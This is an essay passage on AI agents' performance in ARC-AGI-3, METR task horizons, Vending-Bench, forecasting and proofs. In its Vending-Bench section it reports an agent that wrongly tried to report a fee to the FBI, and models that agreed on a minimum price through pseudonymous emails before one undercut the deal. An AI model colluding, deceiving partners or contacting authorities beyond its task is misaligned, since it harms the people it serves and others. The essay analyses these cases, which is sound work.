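At launch, the highest score was 0.50%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recordings of two slightly newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (0.43%) and Claude Opus 4.7 (0.18%), to find out what was going wrong. AI tools compared each model's reasoning with a written strategy for the game, and a person checked the findings.

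Most often, a model identified what an action did but not how it helped. In cd82, Opus 4.7 had found by its fourth action that one key turned the container, and had seen the paint by its sixth. It never combined the turning and the paint to copy the pattern, and it scored zero.

The models also mistook the games for ones in their training data, such as Tetris, Frogger and Pong. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, a game about key combinations, as Breakout, in which the player knocks out bricks with a ball. It then used its actions to test things that matter only in Breakout. People made a similar mistake in the game by Dubey and colleagues, when they walked straight to the princess and missed the hidden rewards.

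As with the monkey that went on avoiding the harmless trap, an agent's success on the first version of a problem could show little about what it had learned. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions on the false assumption that clicking teleported its character. The level was easy enough that the error didn't matter. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but the model kept clicking on the targets.

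The two models failed in different ways. Opus 4.7 tended to settle quickly on a wrong theory and act on it. GPT-5.5 was more likely to mention the right idea but less likely to stick to it. In ar25, a game about mirror images, it identified the reflection but went on considering whether the game was Tetris or Frogger. The evidence for GPT-5.5 is less direct because the normal test did not reveal its reasoning, so the foundation used a separate run that prompted it to explain itself.

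### What the model could remember

The next OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% in July. The result puzzled the company because the same model had solved a long-standing open problem in mathematics and completed the video game Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the harness, the software through which the model played.

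Models like Sol write out private reasoning before they act, but the foundation's standard harness deleted this reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and its brief notes on them, but not the reasoning, so it had to interpret the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once the text exceeded 175,000 characters. A screen has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold about forty screens at most.

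OpenAI changed two settings: one kept Sol's private reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, called compaction, summarised the older part of a long record instead of deleting it. With both changes, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated from the foundation's records that the average human tester scored 48% on the same games.

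Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2% on private games a few days earlier. According to the technology news site The Decoder, it solved five games that no model had solved before, four of them at or above the human level. OpenAI's 38.3% comes from the easier public games, so it does not show that Sol had overtaken Opus 5.

### GPT-6 Astra

In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and the foundation tested it on private games with two harnesses. The standard harness let the model choose which notes to carry forward. The other, the provider adapter, also preserved the model's private reasoning and compacted long conversations. The table gives the results from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* at different settings for how much the model reasons before it acts.

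| Reasoning setting | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Approximate cost, standard harness | Approximate cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
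| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

With the provider adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. At that average, Astra would need about 19 actions on a level where the median person needs 40.

The best language models tend either not to understand a game at all or to play it in about as few actions as people do. This surprised the foundation's researchers, who had expected action efficiency to keep separating people from machines. They thought that even an AI system that solved a game would have to explore much more than a person, which is still true of programs that try everything.

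Astra's notes give some idea of how it managed this. In s5i5, a game about parts that lengthen, shorten and turn, it wrote "L8: hub q2 (8↓). Lengths: 14=1", which records the level, the current rotation and the length of the part with colour number 14. A plan in the same game read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", and other notes listed the coordinates of the control for each operation. In another game, Astra recorded its position, the direction it was facing and whether it was carrying anything. Nobody had given it this notation. Opus 5 had also translated games into algebra in July, but Astra's notes were more precise and compact.

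With a shorthand like this, a model can try out a sequence of moves in writing before using any actions. A model does not necessarily act on what it writes, but in the standard harness Astra no longer had its earlier private reasoning, so it had to depend heavily on its notes.

The foundation also tried Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run programs. For tu93, a maze with guards and moving patrols, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then others for combat and for predicting the patrols, and one to compare its predictions with what happened. The foundation treats these results separately because the human participants had no computer to program and no notepad.

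### Was it the model or the harness?

OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model "saturates" the benchmark with a score of 99.9%. Many reports compare this with Sol's 7.8%, but the two scores come from different harnesses, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. She also notes that Astra scored 96.7% with the provider adapter and no reasoning, but 62.7% with the standard harness and maximum reasoning.

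The harness clearly made a large difference, but she overstates its effect in her headline. Sol had the same kind of memory when it scored 38.3%, on easier games. Astra, the newer model, also did much better than Sol with either harness. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%. With the other, Astra scored 99.9%, and a forum user, intenex, quotes OpenAI as estimating that Sol would score about 30%.

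There is a reasonable case for the standard harness. It gives every company's model the same simple interface, so the scores are comparable. It also provides all the information needed to solve each game, and the foundation thinks a truly general AI should be able to decide for itself what to write down. Outsiders also cannot read the private reasoning that a model carries forward with the provider adapter.

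The provider adapter seems fairer for a comparison with people, because the participants in San Francisco remembered what they had been thinking one move earlier. If an experimenter erased a player's thoughts after every key press and left only some notes, most people would probably do much worse, and we would not conclude that they were bad at coping with novelty. OpenAI also points out that it trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning and uses the same settings in its ordinary products. The comparison is still not exact, because a stored record of reasoning may well be more reliable than a person's memory.

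Whether the harness contains advice about the games matters more for premise 5. Preserving a model's memory gives it no information about containers or paint. Some other harnesses give the model more help. Before launch, a team at Duke University used three of the public games to build one that let a model run code to search its own history. With this harness, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a version of tr87 but stayed at 0% on bp35. The foundation concluded that specially engineered harnesses do not carry over to unfamiliar games. But tr87 was not one of the three games, so the example suggests that this harness carried over to some games and not others.

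By the end of July, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* listed a custom harness called Tycho at 100% on the public games. This score is weak evidence of generality because Tycho's builders could study those games beforehand. The yearly contest is a better test of custom harnesses because it uses private games. Tufa Labs won it with 72.56%, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest entry that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard. It used a freely available model on a single graphics processor, without internet access. The agent tested its ideas in short bursts of actions and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable programs. Its engineers had told it to work this way, so the score is partly due to them. Astra, by contrast, developed its notation without such instructions.

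According to The Decoder, Chollet sees "a potential parity issue" if each company uses its own settings, but accepts this as long as the settings and costs are clearly reported. The foundation now publishes results for both harnesses.

### How strong is the comparison with people?

The human baseline is demanding in one way, because it excludes everyone who failed to complete the level. An agent that finishes nearly every level and beats the baseline on 96% of them is well ahead of the typical participant, who did not finish most games. Even Astra's 62.7% with the standard harness is higher than OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average tester, and the testers played easier games. Neither result shows how Astra compares with the best human players, because the baseline is the median and the score is capped.

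The study also gave people little reason to save actions. They earned $5 for each finished game, however many keys they pressed, and their time was limited, so it made sense to press a few keys and see what happened. An AI model can think at length before each move without lowering its score. The models did not know how the foundation would score them either, but their way of working suits a test that counts actions. Researchers could test how much this matters by paying another group of people to use as few actions as possible and giving them as much time as they want. This group might do considerably better than the current baseline.

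Keeping the test games private prevents a model from memorising them, but its developers can still train it on huge numbers of similar games. The foundation believes something like this happened with its earlier puzzles. While solving one of them, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly used the benchmark's number code for colours, although the prompt had not mentioned the code or the benchmark. Developers can have a model invent puzzles, solve them and learn from the solutions that pass a check, and can repeat this millions of times. A "new" puzzle in the test may then differ only slightly from many the model has practised.

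Nothing published about Astra settles whether OpenAI trained it on games similar to those in ARC-AGI-3. The rise from under 1% to nearly 100% in about half a year is what we would expect if developers had trained their models on such games, but the foundation's analysis and OpenAI's memory experiment also point to causes unrelated to that training. Some of the human participants had presumably played video games for years, too.

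ARC-AGI-3's count of actions captures only part of Chollet's own definition of intelligence, which divides skill by a system's prior knowledge and experience. The benchmark does not lower a model's score for having practised on a million similar games. It can therefore show that an agent learns a new game in fewer steps than a person, but not that the agent needed less preparation to do so.

Astra used actions more efficiently than people did, but it was far more expensive. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each. Latent Space, a newsletter about AI, quotes a similar figure from Chollet, roughly $360. The foundation paid people about $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. Since they finished only 42% of their attempts at the public games, a finished game cost about $35, roughly a tenth of Astra's cost. The foundation also estimates that the energy a person's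 brain uses costs less than a tenth of a cent per game, but that figure should be compared with the cost of the model's electricity alone. AI prices change quickly, and the high price doesn't affect whether Astra's solutions count.

These games cover only a narrow range of unfamiliar situations. They are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Each has a fixed goal, a small set of actions and a clear signal when the player finishes a level. Nothing changes while the player thinks, and there are no opponents. A person who moves to a foreign country or starts a company has none of these advantages, and often has to decide what would count as success. Premise 5 is only that AI agents match or exceed people in some domains, and the evidence supports it for unfamiliar games of this kind.

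The foundation defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that Astra is AGI. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI.

### Robustness and later models

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for years, often against strong opposition, that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), written on the day the results came out, he was impressed that Astra had built such models and felt vindicated. But he said the key question was how robust this ability was. He expected many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world, and better results where a computer can check the answer. He also complained that outsiders knew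 little about how the system worked, which made it hard to predict where it would fail.

Later results show at least that Astra's result was not a fluke. ARC Prize's *Results* lists these scores, along with scores on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of static puzzles that come with worked examples.

| Model | Date (2026) | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September | 83.9% | 72.44% |
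| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (updated) | October | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Inkling 2 Small | November | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 95.8% | 100% |

Models from three companies now score above 97%. The rows are not strictly comparable, because GPT-5.6's score comes from the standard harness, while GPT-6.2, according to Faisal, needed the provider adapter to reach 100%. Still, the differences are large enough to show that skill at the older puzzles does not guarantee skill at the games. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small are within about two points of each other on ARC-AGI-2 but 70 points apart on ARC-AGI-3. The puzzle scores alone would have suggested that the two models were about equally good at handling new problems.

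Marcus's question remains open despite high scores from several companies' models, because all these models took the same kind of test. To measure robustness, researchers could change the appearance of a game while keeping its rules, as Dubey and colleagues did. They could also change a rule halfway through, or make an action fail occasionally at random. A player who has really learned how a game works should notice the change and adjust. Researchers would need to test people on the same altered games, because people might well have trouble too.

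The foundation is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and whether AI systems can improve themselves. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Nicky Case and Nora Danger, who built a puzzle-solving program without neural networks, already describe the successor, ARC-AGI-4, as a test of open-ended innovation. Such a test will need a different kind of score. Counting actions works only if the designers know in advance what the player should achieve, and an innovation may be valuable because nobody had thought of it as a goal.

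## AI agents on long tasks and at predicting outcomes

The ARC-AGI-3 games show how quickly agents learn. Premise 5 also covers foresight, but the games take people only minutes, so they show little about how far ahead agents can work. For an AI agent, a "long horizon" can mean completing tasks that take people a long time, keeping to a goal through thousands of steps, or predicting events that are months away. These are distinct, as delay, steps and alternatives are in animals.

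Completing work that would take a person a long time, carrying out many steps and predicting distant events are different abilities, and an agent may have one without the others. An agent that writes a whole program in one attempt can finish a day of human work in a few steps. Restocking a simulated vending machine for a year takes thousands of steps, most of them easy. A model that estimates who will win an election next spring predicts months ahead but answers only one question.

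### Tasks that take people hours or days

The best-known measure of how well AI agents handle long tasks comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) introduced the task time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that an agent completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. The agent is typically several times faster than a skilled person on the tasks it completes, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, partly because it can often write code in one go and has less to look up.

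METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long (the square root of 1 × 4). Agents attempt each task several times, and each attempt either passes or fails. METR (2026) explains how it then fits a logistic curve to the results. With base-2 logarithms, the formula is

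p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h ÷ t)))

Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which determines how much p drops each time t doubles.

Suppose a hypothetical agent has a 50% horizon of 8 hours and a slope of 0.6. Eight hours is three doublings of one hour, so for a one-hour task the exponent is −0.6 × 3 = −1.8. The predicted chance of success is then 1 ÷ (1 + e^−1.8) = 1 ÷ (1 + 0.165), or about 86%.

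| Time a skilled person needs | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 95% |
| 1 hour | 86% |
| 4 hours | 65% |
| 8 hours | 50% |
| 32 hours | 23% |

The same formula gives the horizon for any level of reliability. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. Dividing that by 0.6 gives 2.3 doublings, so the 80% horizon is about 1.6 hours. The 99% horizon would be less than two and a half minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks to estimate them, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

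A model's success rate can vary widely between tasks that are about as long as its 50% horizon. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task, because a thousand people could divide them up. Its typical long task is more like repairing a complicated program, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

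### How long the horizon is now

In March 2026, after correcting a mistake in its calculations, METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, at about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed in January that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought this was much too low. In May METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

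METR therefore needed longer tasks. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the update found that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. In January, METR (2026) had estimated a doubling time of 196 days, using models going back to GPT-2 in 2019. If a working week is 40 hours, task length rose from 12 hours in February to 40 in September, which is one doubling every four months. But the two figures come from different sets of tasks, so the agreement with the 3.6-month estimate may be partly luck.

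The interval for Opus 4.6 is wide partly because METR's earlier suite had only about 230 tasks to cover everything from one second to more than 20 hours, with none longer than 30 hours, so a few tasks could change the result a lot. When METR left out the tasks that anyone can read online, its estimate for the model fell from 12 hours to about 7. Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks, which counts against leaked answers as the explanation. The drop came almost entirely from a few tasks about making programs run better, which this model is generally good at.

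The choice of curve also affects the estimated horizon. A capable model occasionally fails a task that should take a minute. To fit such failures, METR has to use a flatter curve, which stays above 50% up to longer task lengths. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to a little over 2 hours.

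The human times are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts come within a factor of three of a task's true length. If nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates the time, and 80% of those estimates come within a factor of four. Most of the human times in the November suite are estimates of this kind, so "a working week" is a rough figure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a forum post, recalculates the older results while allowing for this uncertainty. An error in human times as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. So we can be fairly confident that the horizon is growing fast, but much less confident of its length at any one moment.

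Doubling the horizon does not always require the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty increases steadily with the logarithm of the time people take. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were only slightly harder for the systems than tasks that take people 2 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth in horizons probably required less progress than it appeared to on METR's chart.

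We can't tell from an agent's horizon alone whether it can do a week's work as well as people, because METR uses only the times of people who succeeded and leaves out those who gave up. When ErnestScribbler included the failed human attempts, the models' horizons rose by 28 to 47%. An agent that succeeds half the time at week-long tasks may be better or worse than a typical contractor, depending on how often contractors fail.

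The people who did METR's tasks also came to each one with no knowledge of the project, like a new employee or a freelancer. A programmer who knows the code well would often be much faster, so METR warns that an 8-hour horizon does not mean an agent can do a professional's daily work. The tasks in the older suite are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a computer can check. In its 2025 study, METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks.

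Completing long tasks is also imperfect evidence of foresight. An agent that repairs a program can run it after every change and read the error message, so it can finish a large job by fixing one problem at a time without predicting much. The apes that used each stick to fetch a longer one may have worked in a similar way. The agent still needs to keep track of its goal and of what it has tried.

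### Staying on course

Over a long run, an agent has to catch its own mistakes. If one step in a hundred contains a mistake that would ruin the task if left uncorrected, and the agent corrects none of them, its chance of getting through a thousand steps is only about 1 in 23,000. If it makes just as many mistakes but notices and repairs 99 out of every 100, only one step in 10,000 goes wrong for good, and the agent gets through the thousand steps about 90% of the time.

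The company Andon Labs built Vending-Bench to test this kind of persistence. In the simulation, an agent runs a vending machine business for months, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Each decision is simple, but there are many, and early ones affect later ones. In the first version, from early 2025, the human baseline was $844. IntuitionLabs, a software company, reports that leading models of that year earned thousands of dollars on average. This is weak evidence that the models outperform people, because the baseline came from one person who had never played before and spent about five hours on it.

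Some runs also went much worse than the averages suggest. The Decoder reported that every model had runs that failed after it misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or fell into what the researchers called "meltdown" loops, from which it seldom recovered. Typically, an agent believed that goods had arrived when they had not, and then either repeated itself or gave up. In one run, an agent decided that its business had closed, and then tried to report the continuing $2 daily fee to the FBI as a crime. These breakdowns happened however much text the model could keep in view, so a larger memory would not have been enough to prevent them, and the agents needed to check their beliefs about the business against the evidence.

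Vending-Bench 2 lasts a full simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. Epoch AI, a research group, says that Andon Labs puts the earnings of a strong human strategy at roughly $63,000, and that even the top models have made only a small fraction of that. But Andon Labs estimated this figure rather than measuring it with people who ran the simulated business. Both this high baseline and the low one of $844 are poor substitutes for a proper sample of human players, and they lead to opposite conclusions about how models compare with people.

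In a competitive version in the summer of 2026, three models ran rival vending machines on the same busy street and could email each other under pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. This figure is not comparable with the $63,000, because the machines competed for customers. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to the others and soon sold below it. This could have been a shrewd plan, if the model expected its rivals to keep their prices high while it undercut them, but it could equally have been inconsistency. Researchers could check the model's private reasoning to see whether it already meant to undercut the others when it made the offer.

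Running a real shop has been harder than running a simulated one. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs let a version of Claude manage a small office shop in San Francisco for several weeks. It handled the stock, prices and orders, but lost money at first because of a discount scheme and other mistakes. Real customers can persuade a shopkeeper to agree to things, and simulated customers at the time tried much less hard to do so.

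Long video games offer another test. In 2025 Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue, a role-playing game with many hours of travel, battles and puzzles. Its first full run took roughly 800 hours and its second roughly 400, while people usually need 25 to 30. Hours are a crude basis for comparison, because much of the extra time went to waiting for the model to respond, and its harness helped it read the map. Google's report on the model describes a more revealing mistake, in which it spent many hours looking for a tea to give a guard. The tea exists only in a later remake of the game. The model had presumably learned about the remake from its training text, and it kept acting on this knowledge although nothing on the screen supported it.

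GPT-5.6 Sol has since completed the remake, Pokémon FireRed. This popular 2004 game is a good test of whether an agent can keep pursuing a goal over a long task, but a poor test of how it handles novelty, because complete guides to the game are widely available online. The invented games of ARC-AGI-3 are better at testing novelty but worse at testing sustained pursuit of a goal. A week-long game with unfamiliar rules, played by both people and agents, would test both abilities.

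### Predicting events

An agent can succeed at all these tasks by reacting well to events as they happen. To test whether a model can predict events, researchers have to ask it for forecasts beforehand. They usually grade these with the Brier score, the average of (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

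ForecastBench, a test by the Forecasting Research Institute, consists of questions about events whose outcomes are not yet known, such as elections, prices and conflicts, so the answers cannot have been in a model's training text. The institute compares models with members of the public and with superforecasters, who are people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments.

By October 2025 the best models had overtaken the public but not the superforecasters. The superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, had 0.101, after the institute adjusted for question difficulty. The gap was modest: a forecaster who gave the right answer a 70% chance every time would score 0.09, between the two. The institute projected from the rate of improvement that models would catch up around November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. GPT-4.5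 is far behind today's models, so its score is out of date. The projection makes it plausible that current models are level with superforecasters, but it extrapolates from old scores and doesn't test current models.

Even a draw would need careful interpretation. Some of the questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and some versions of the test give the model the current market price. A model that repeats this price will do well by relying on the bettors' forecasts. Good forecasters also rely heavily on base rates, which are how often similar events happen. To predict whether a president will leave office this year, it helps more to know how often presidents leave office than to imagine how this one might leave.

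### Predicting experiments

Forecasting an election also differs from predicting the effects of one's own actions, which is the subject of premise 3. The closest thing to a direct test is to describe an experiment to an agent and ask it to predict the result.

In 2024, Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues published BrainBench, an early test of how well language models predict the results of neuroscience studies. They took summaries of recent studies and altered the results in a copy of each, for example by turning an increase into a decrease. The language models and 171 human experts had to tell the real version from the altered one. The models were right 81% of the time on average and the experts 63%. The same year, Luke Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 predict the effects in 70 survey experiments on Americans, and its predictions correlated with the real effects at 0.85. The correlation was no lower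 for studies that were unpublished when OpenAI trained the model, so it was not just remembering published results.

BrainBench is easier than real foresight because the reader sees the true result and only has to recognise it. Predicting which of two ideas will work better is harder. In a 2025 paper, *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues collected pairs of competing research ideas from conference papers and tested whether a language model could predict which had done better in the experiments. All the test pairs came from papers published after the model's training data ended.

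| Who predicted | Questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 25 human experts | Language research | 48.9% |
| GPT-4.1 with extra training and a search tool | Language research | 64.4% |
| The same system | All test pairs | 77% |
| Untrained models such as o3, with the same search tool | All test pairs | About as good as guessing |

The experts did no better than chance on questions from their own field, about the kind of choice researchers make every week. This is awkward for premise 3 and also interesting for premise 5. People imagine the results of their experiments in advance, which no other animal seems to do, but on questions this close, their imagined results did little to help them predict the real ones.

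The model's success is also narrower than it looks. Wen and colleagues had trained it on about 6,000 similar pairs, and o3, a strong general model without this training, could not do the task at all. In Ngo's terms, the trained model's success is closer to a task-based skill than to a general ability. Current models are much stronger than o3, so they may no longer need the training.

An agent's own work would provide a better test than any of these. Before each important step, the agent would write down what it expects to happen and how sure it is, and researchers would score these predictions as they score forecasts. Astra already did something similar when it wrote a program that compared its predictions for a maze with what happened. If people doing the same task also wrote down their expectations, researchers could compare their foresight with the agent's at each step, without confusing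 it with speed or knowledge.

### Proofs that nobody had found

The strongest evidence that AI can solve long problems nobody had solved before comes from mathematics. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported on his blog. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called the result "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year".

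The problem concerns two ways of reducing a square table of numbers to a single number. If the rows of a small table are a, b and c, d, its determinant is ad − bc and its permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, both are sums of a huge number of products, and they differ only in the signs. The minus signs allow shortcuts, so a computer can find the determinant of a table with 30 rows in tens of thousands of operations, while the best known methods for the permanent take billions. Researchers had long suspected that no method could close this gap. The new proofs confirm this by showing that the number of additions and multiplications the permanent requires grows faster than any fixed power of the number of rows.

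No one had found this proof before, so no training text contained it. In Chollet's terms, the problem was new to the developers as well as to the system. Specialists had tried for more than forty years, so the machines clearly outperformed people on this problem. A proof is also a long sequence of dependent steps, and one wrong step can invalidate it, so this proof is good evidence of accuracy over many steps.

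It is weaker evidence of foresight, because a mathematical argument can be checked. Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that verifies every step. Suppose that an AI system finds a correct proof in only one out of a thousand attempts. With a perfect checker it can discard the failures, and after three thousand attempts it will have succeeded about 95% of the time. It need not have foreseen which attempt would work. (Whether the systems worked like this is another matter, and they may have had a good sense of where each approach would lead.)

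Suppose a judge replaces the checker, and accepts every good attempt but also one bad attempt in a hundred. If only one attempt in a thousand is good, the judge will accept that one and about ten bad ones, so an accepted answer is right only about 9% of the time. Rejecting 99% of bad attempts would be excellent by most standards, and people judging ideas in business, politics or research are much less accurate than that.

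### Where feedback is slow or unclear

Training has the same weakness as searching. Developers improve models by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour led to a good score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that this method has worked well for programming and mathematics, where a computer can score the answer, and is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm. We should therefore expect the gap between AI and people to depend on how easy the work is to check.

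METR's November update included some tasks that test judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. There were too few such tasks to show how fast models are improving at judgement, but the results show that a model that can finish a week of programming may still fail at something a thoughtful person can do in an afternoon.

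Results from inside OpenAI are similar. In September, the company announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decided which ideas and results to pursue. Two months later, OpenAI published figures on how its agents handled tasks from its own researchers. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They did well at checking on the training of new models but failed three quarters of the complex programming tasks involving the software that runs finished models.

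In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the investor Ramez Naam (2026) takes such figures as proof that METR's chart is badly misleading. He looks at the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time in real work. Faisal gives this as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google, while extrapolations from METR's results to the same models are 33 and 41 times as long. Naam also finds that the gap has grown since June.

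The gap is real, but an 80% horizon exaggerates it. Take the earlier invented agent, with a 50% horizon of 8 hours and an 80% horizon of 1.6 hours. Suppose 15% of office tasks fail whatever their length, because the request was unclear, a file was missing or the task was impossible. The agent's 50% horizon falls only to about 5.3 hours, but its 80% horizon falls to about 20 minutes, even though its ability to do long tasks hasn't changed. OpenAI's figures look rather like this, since agents that complete nearly half of all tasks lasting two to four hours are plainly capable of more than 16 minutes' work. A human employee would face some of the same unclear requests and missing files, but a good one would ask about them as part of the job.

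Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's daily work and compared them with the organisation's standard for employees. None met the standard, including the two models that lead Epoch's overall index of AI capabilities. Both come from families that score close to 100% on ARC-AGI-3, so mastery of unfamiliar games did not carry over to research work that experienced colleagues judge.

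Slow and unclear feedback makes prediction harder for people as well as models, as with the experts who could not pick the better of two research ideas. In a fair comparison, METR staff would write their own evaluation designs, and colleagues would judge these alongside the models' designs without knowing who wrote which. Some of the human designs would surely fail too. The models' designs are also improving. METR rated those from a year ago "clearly below the bar" and those from Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar".

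## AI agents on tests built for animals, and what makes a comparison fair

Comparing AI agents with other animals requires tasks that work without language, which rules out repairing programs or forecasting elections. Psychologists have built such tasks for more than a century, and AI researchers have used them to test machines since 2019. Premise 5 compares AI agents only with people, but animal tests are relevant to it because they cover everyday physical problems, which most programming and mathematics benchmarks leave out.

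### A virtual laboratory

In 2019 Matthew Crosby and colleagues launched a competition in Animal-AI, a simulated arena where an agent steers a ball-shaped body among walls, ramps, tunnels and movable blocks. Green and yellow balls count as food, touching a red ball or a red patch of floor costs points and ends the attempt, and the score drops slowly over time, which favours a direct route (Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues, 2024, *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*). More than 60 entrants submitted agents without having seen the tests, which Crosby and colleagues had based on animal experiments.

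The organisers later published all 900 tasks, arranged in ten levels. On the first level, the agent only has to reach the food. Level 8 tests whether it keeps track of food that has disappeared behind something, and level 10 tests whether it can use objects as tools. In *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment*, Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues (2022) had 59 children aged six to ten play 40 of the tasks, to compare the children with the agents from the competition. On the level with fixed obstacles, the weaker children did about as well as the stronger agents among the top ten.

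Mecattaf's group then gave the same 40 tasks to three language models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models completed some of the easiest tasks, but their success rate fell close to zero on the later levels, and the children did clearly better. The children had watched a two-minute introductory video. Giving the models a worked example instead barely changed their scores on the first three levels.

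But the children and the models played under different conditions. A child could correct course at every moment. A model had to write a short script, such as "turn 90 degrees, then go forward 10", and received only one picture, after the script had run, so a model that turned halfway round never saw food to its side. Models often aimed almost correctly, slid past the food and had to turn back. To save money, the researchers allowed at most 30 scripts per task and gave the models no memory of earlier tasks, whereas the children could learn from one task to the next.

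A model that failed on level 8 may have forgotten the hidden food, or it may have known where the food was but been unable to steer to it within 30 scripts. Mecattaf and colleagues acknowledge that steering may have been harder than the problem a task was meant to test. The models they tested are also more than two years old, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

### Nine rodent experiments in text

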